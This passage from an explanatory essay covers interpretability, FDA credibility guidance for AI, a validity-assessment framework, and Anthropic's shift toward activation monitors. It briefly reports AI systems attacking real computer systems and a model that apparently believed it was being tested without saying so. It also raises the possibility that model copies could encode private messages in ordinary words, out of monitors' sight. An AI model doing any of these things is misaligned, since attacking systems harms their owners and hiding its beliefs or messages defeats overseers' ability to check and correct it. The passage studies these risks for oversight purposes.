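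The ambitious goal may be closer than it seemed a year ago. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that people can now understand most neurons in large language models. From preliminary checks of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important update but thinks some of the excitement went too far.

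If the estimate proves correct, researchers will find it much easier to label the parts of a circuit. They will still have to show how those parts work together to produce a behaviour, and whether another explanation would fit equally well.

### What regulators and companies do now

Regulators have begun to apply similar standards to AI, but mainly to its predictions. The FDA's 2023 device guidance excludes stand-alone machine learning, but M15 includes it. For models that combine machine learning with physical equations, the FDA's Pathmanathan recommended at the agency's 2024 webinar that manufacturers separate the two as far as possible and apply the device guidance only to the equations. This may be difficult when the parts depend on each other. He said the agency hoped to publish more specific advice.

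The FDA also published draft guidance in early 2025 on judging the credibility of AI in drug development. The guidance was still a draft when Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026) worked through its seven steps in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*. Those steps closely follow the ones for medical devices.

Smith and colleagues apply the steps to a model that could make clinical trials smaller. The model predicts how each participant would do without the new treatment. Statisticians use the predictions to account for some of the differences between participants, so they need fewer people to detect an effect. The question of interest is whether the smaller trial would still have a good enough chance of detecting the effect.

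Model influence depends on how many participants the developer removes from the plan. If the developer removes only a few, a poor model does little damage and its influence is low. The same model can have high influence if the developer removes many.

Smith and colleagues rate the consequence of a wrong decision as low, because a trial that is too small doesn't bias the results or weaken protections for participants. They treat the risk as the drug company's. This rating is debatable, since patients also lose if an effective drug fails its trial. Three of the four authors work for Unlearn.AI, which develops models of this kind, so an independent reader should check the rating.

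The FDA's draft helps people decide whether to trust an AI model's predictions, which is different from deciding whether an account of its inner workings is true. Ramachandram and colleagues point out that many regulations call for transparency, but few define a sufficient explanation or specify how to evaluate one.

The "Validity Case" that Mukundan and colleagues propose comes closer, because it covers the interpretation of an output as well as its accuracy. It is meant for AI systems that make consequential claims about people. An institution would have to state each claim, provide evidence for it and explain the limits of its use. An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

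| Finding | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution rewrites or withdraws it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak | The institution gathers more evidence, narrows the use or doesn't rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may use it only in that way, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | The institution suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions |

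In Mukundan and colleagues' main example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts how long employees stay. The employer wants to reject applicants with low scores automatically, and its managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims: that the model can predict who will stay, that the score measures diligence, and that automatic rejection will improve hiring. The model's record supports only the first, and only for the kind of people the employer hired in the past. Mukundan and colleagues would have the employer withdraw the claim about diligence and hold off on automatic rejection until it has evidence about all applicants and about the effects of the policy.

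The same conclusions would apply to the error signal. The evidence supports using it to choose answers for review, but is too weak to justify releasing unflagged answers on new topics. The claim that the signal measures competition between answers needs its own evidence, as does the claim about diligence.

AI companies have to make such decisions without a settled procedure. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term effort to understand networks fully and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more of what it is doing. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways,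 for example by attacking real computer systems, and the team needs to find out why.

Lindsey argues that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text shows why evaluation matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it to reconstruct activations, and nothing in the training directly rewards true or readable descriptions. In principle, the two copies of the model that write and read these descriptions could learn to use ordinary words as a private code. So when the tool's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, the team sought confirmation from independent methods.

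Before relying on a monitor that reads activations, a company would need to know how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. In the invented example, somebody already knew which 200 answers were wrong, but a company that monitors AI agents at work has no such list. The company can plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches, but then it has to show that the planted cases resemble the ones it hasn't found.
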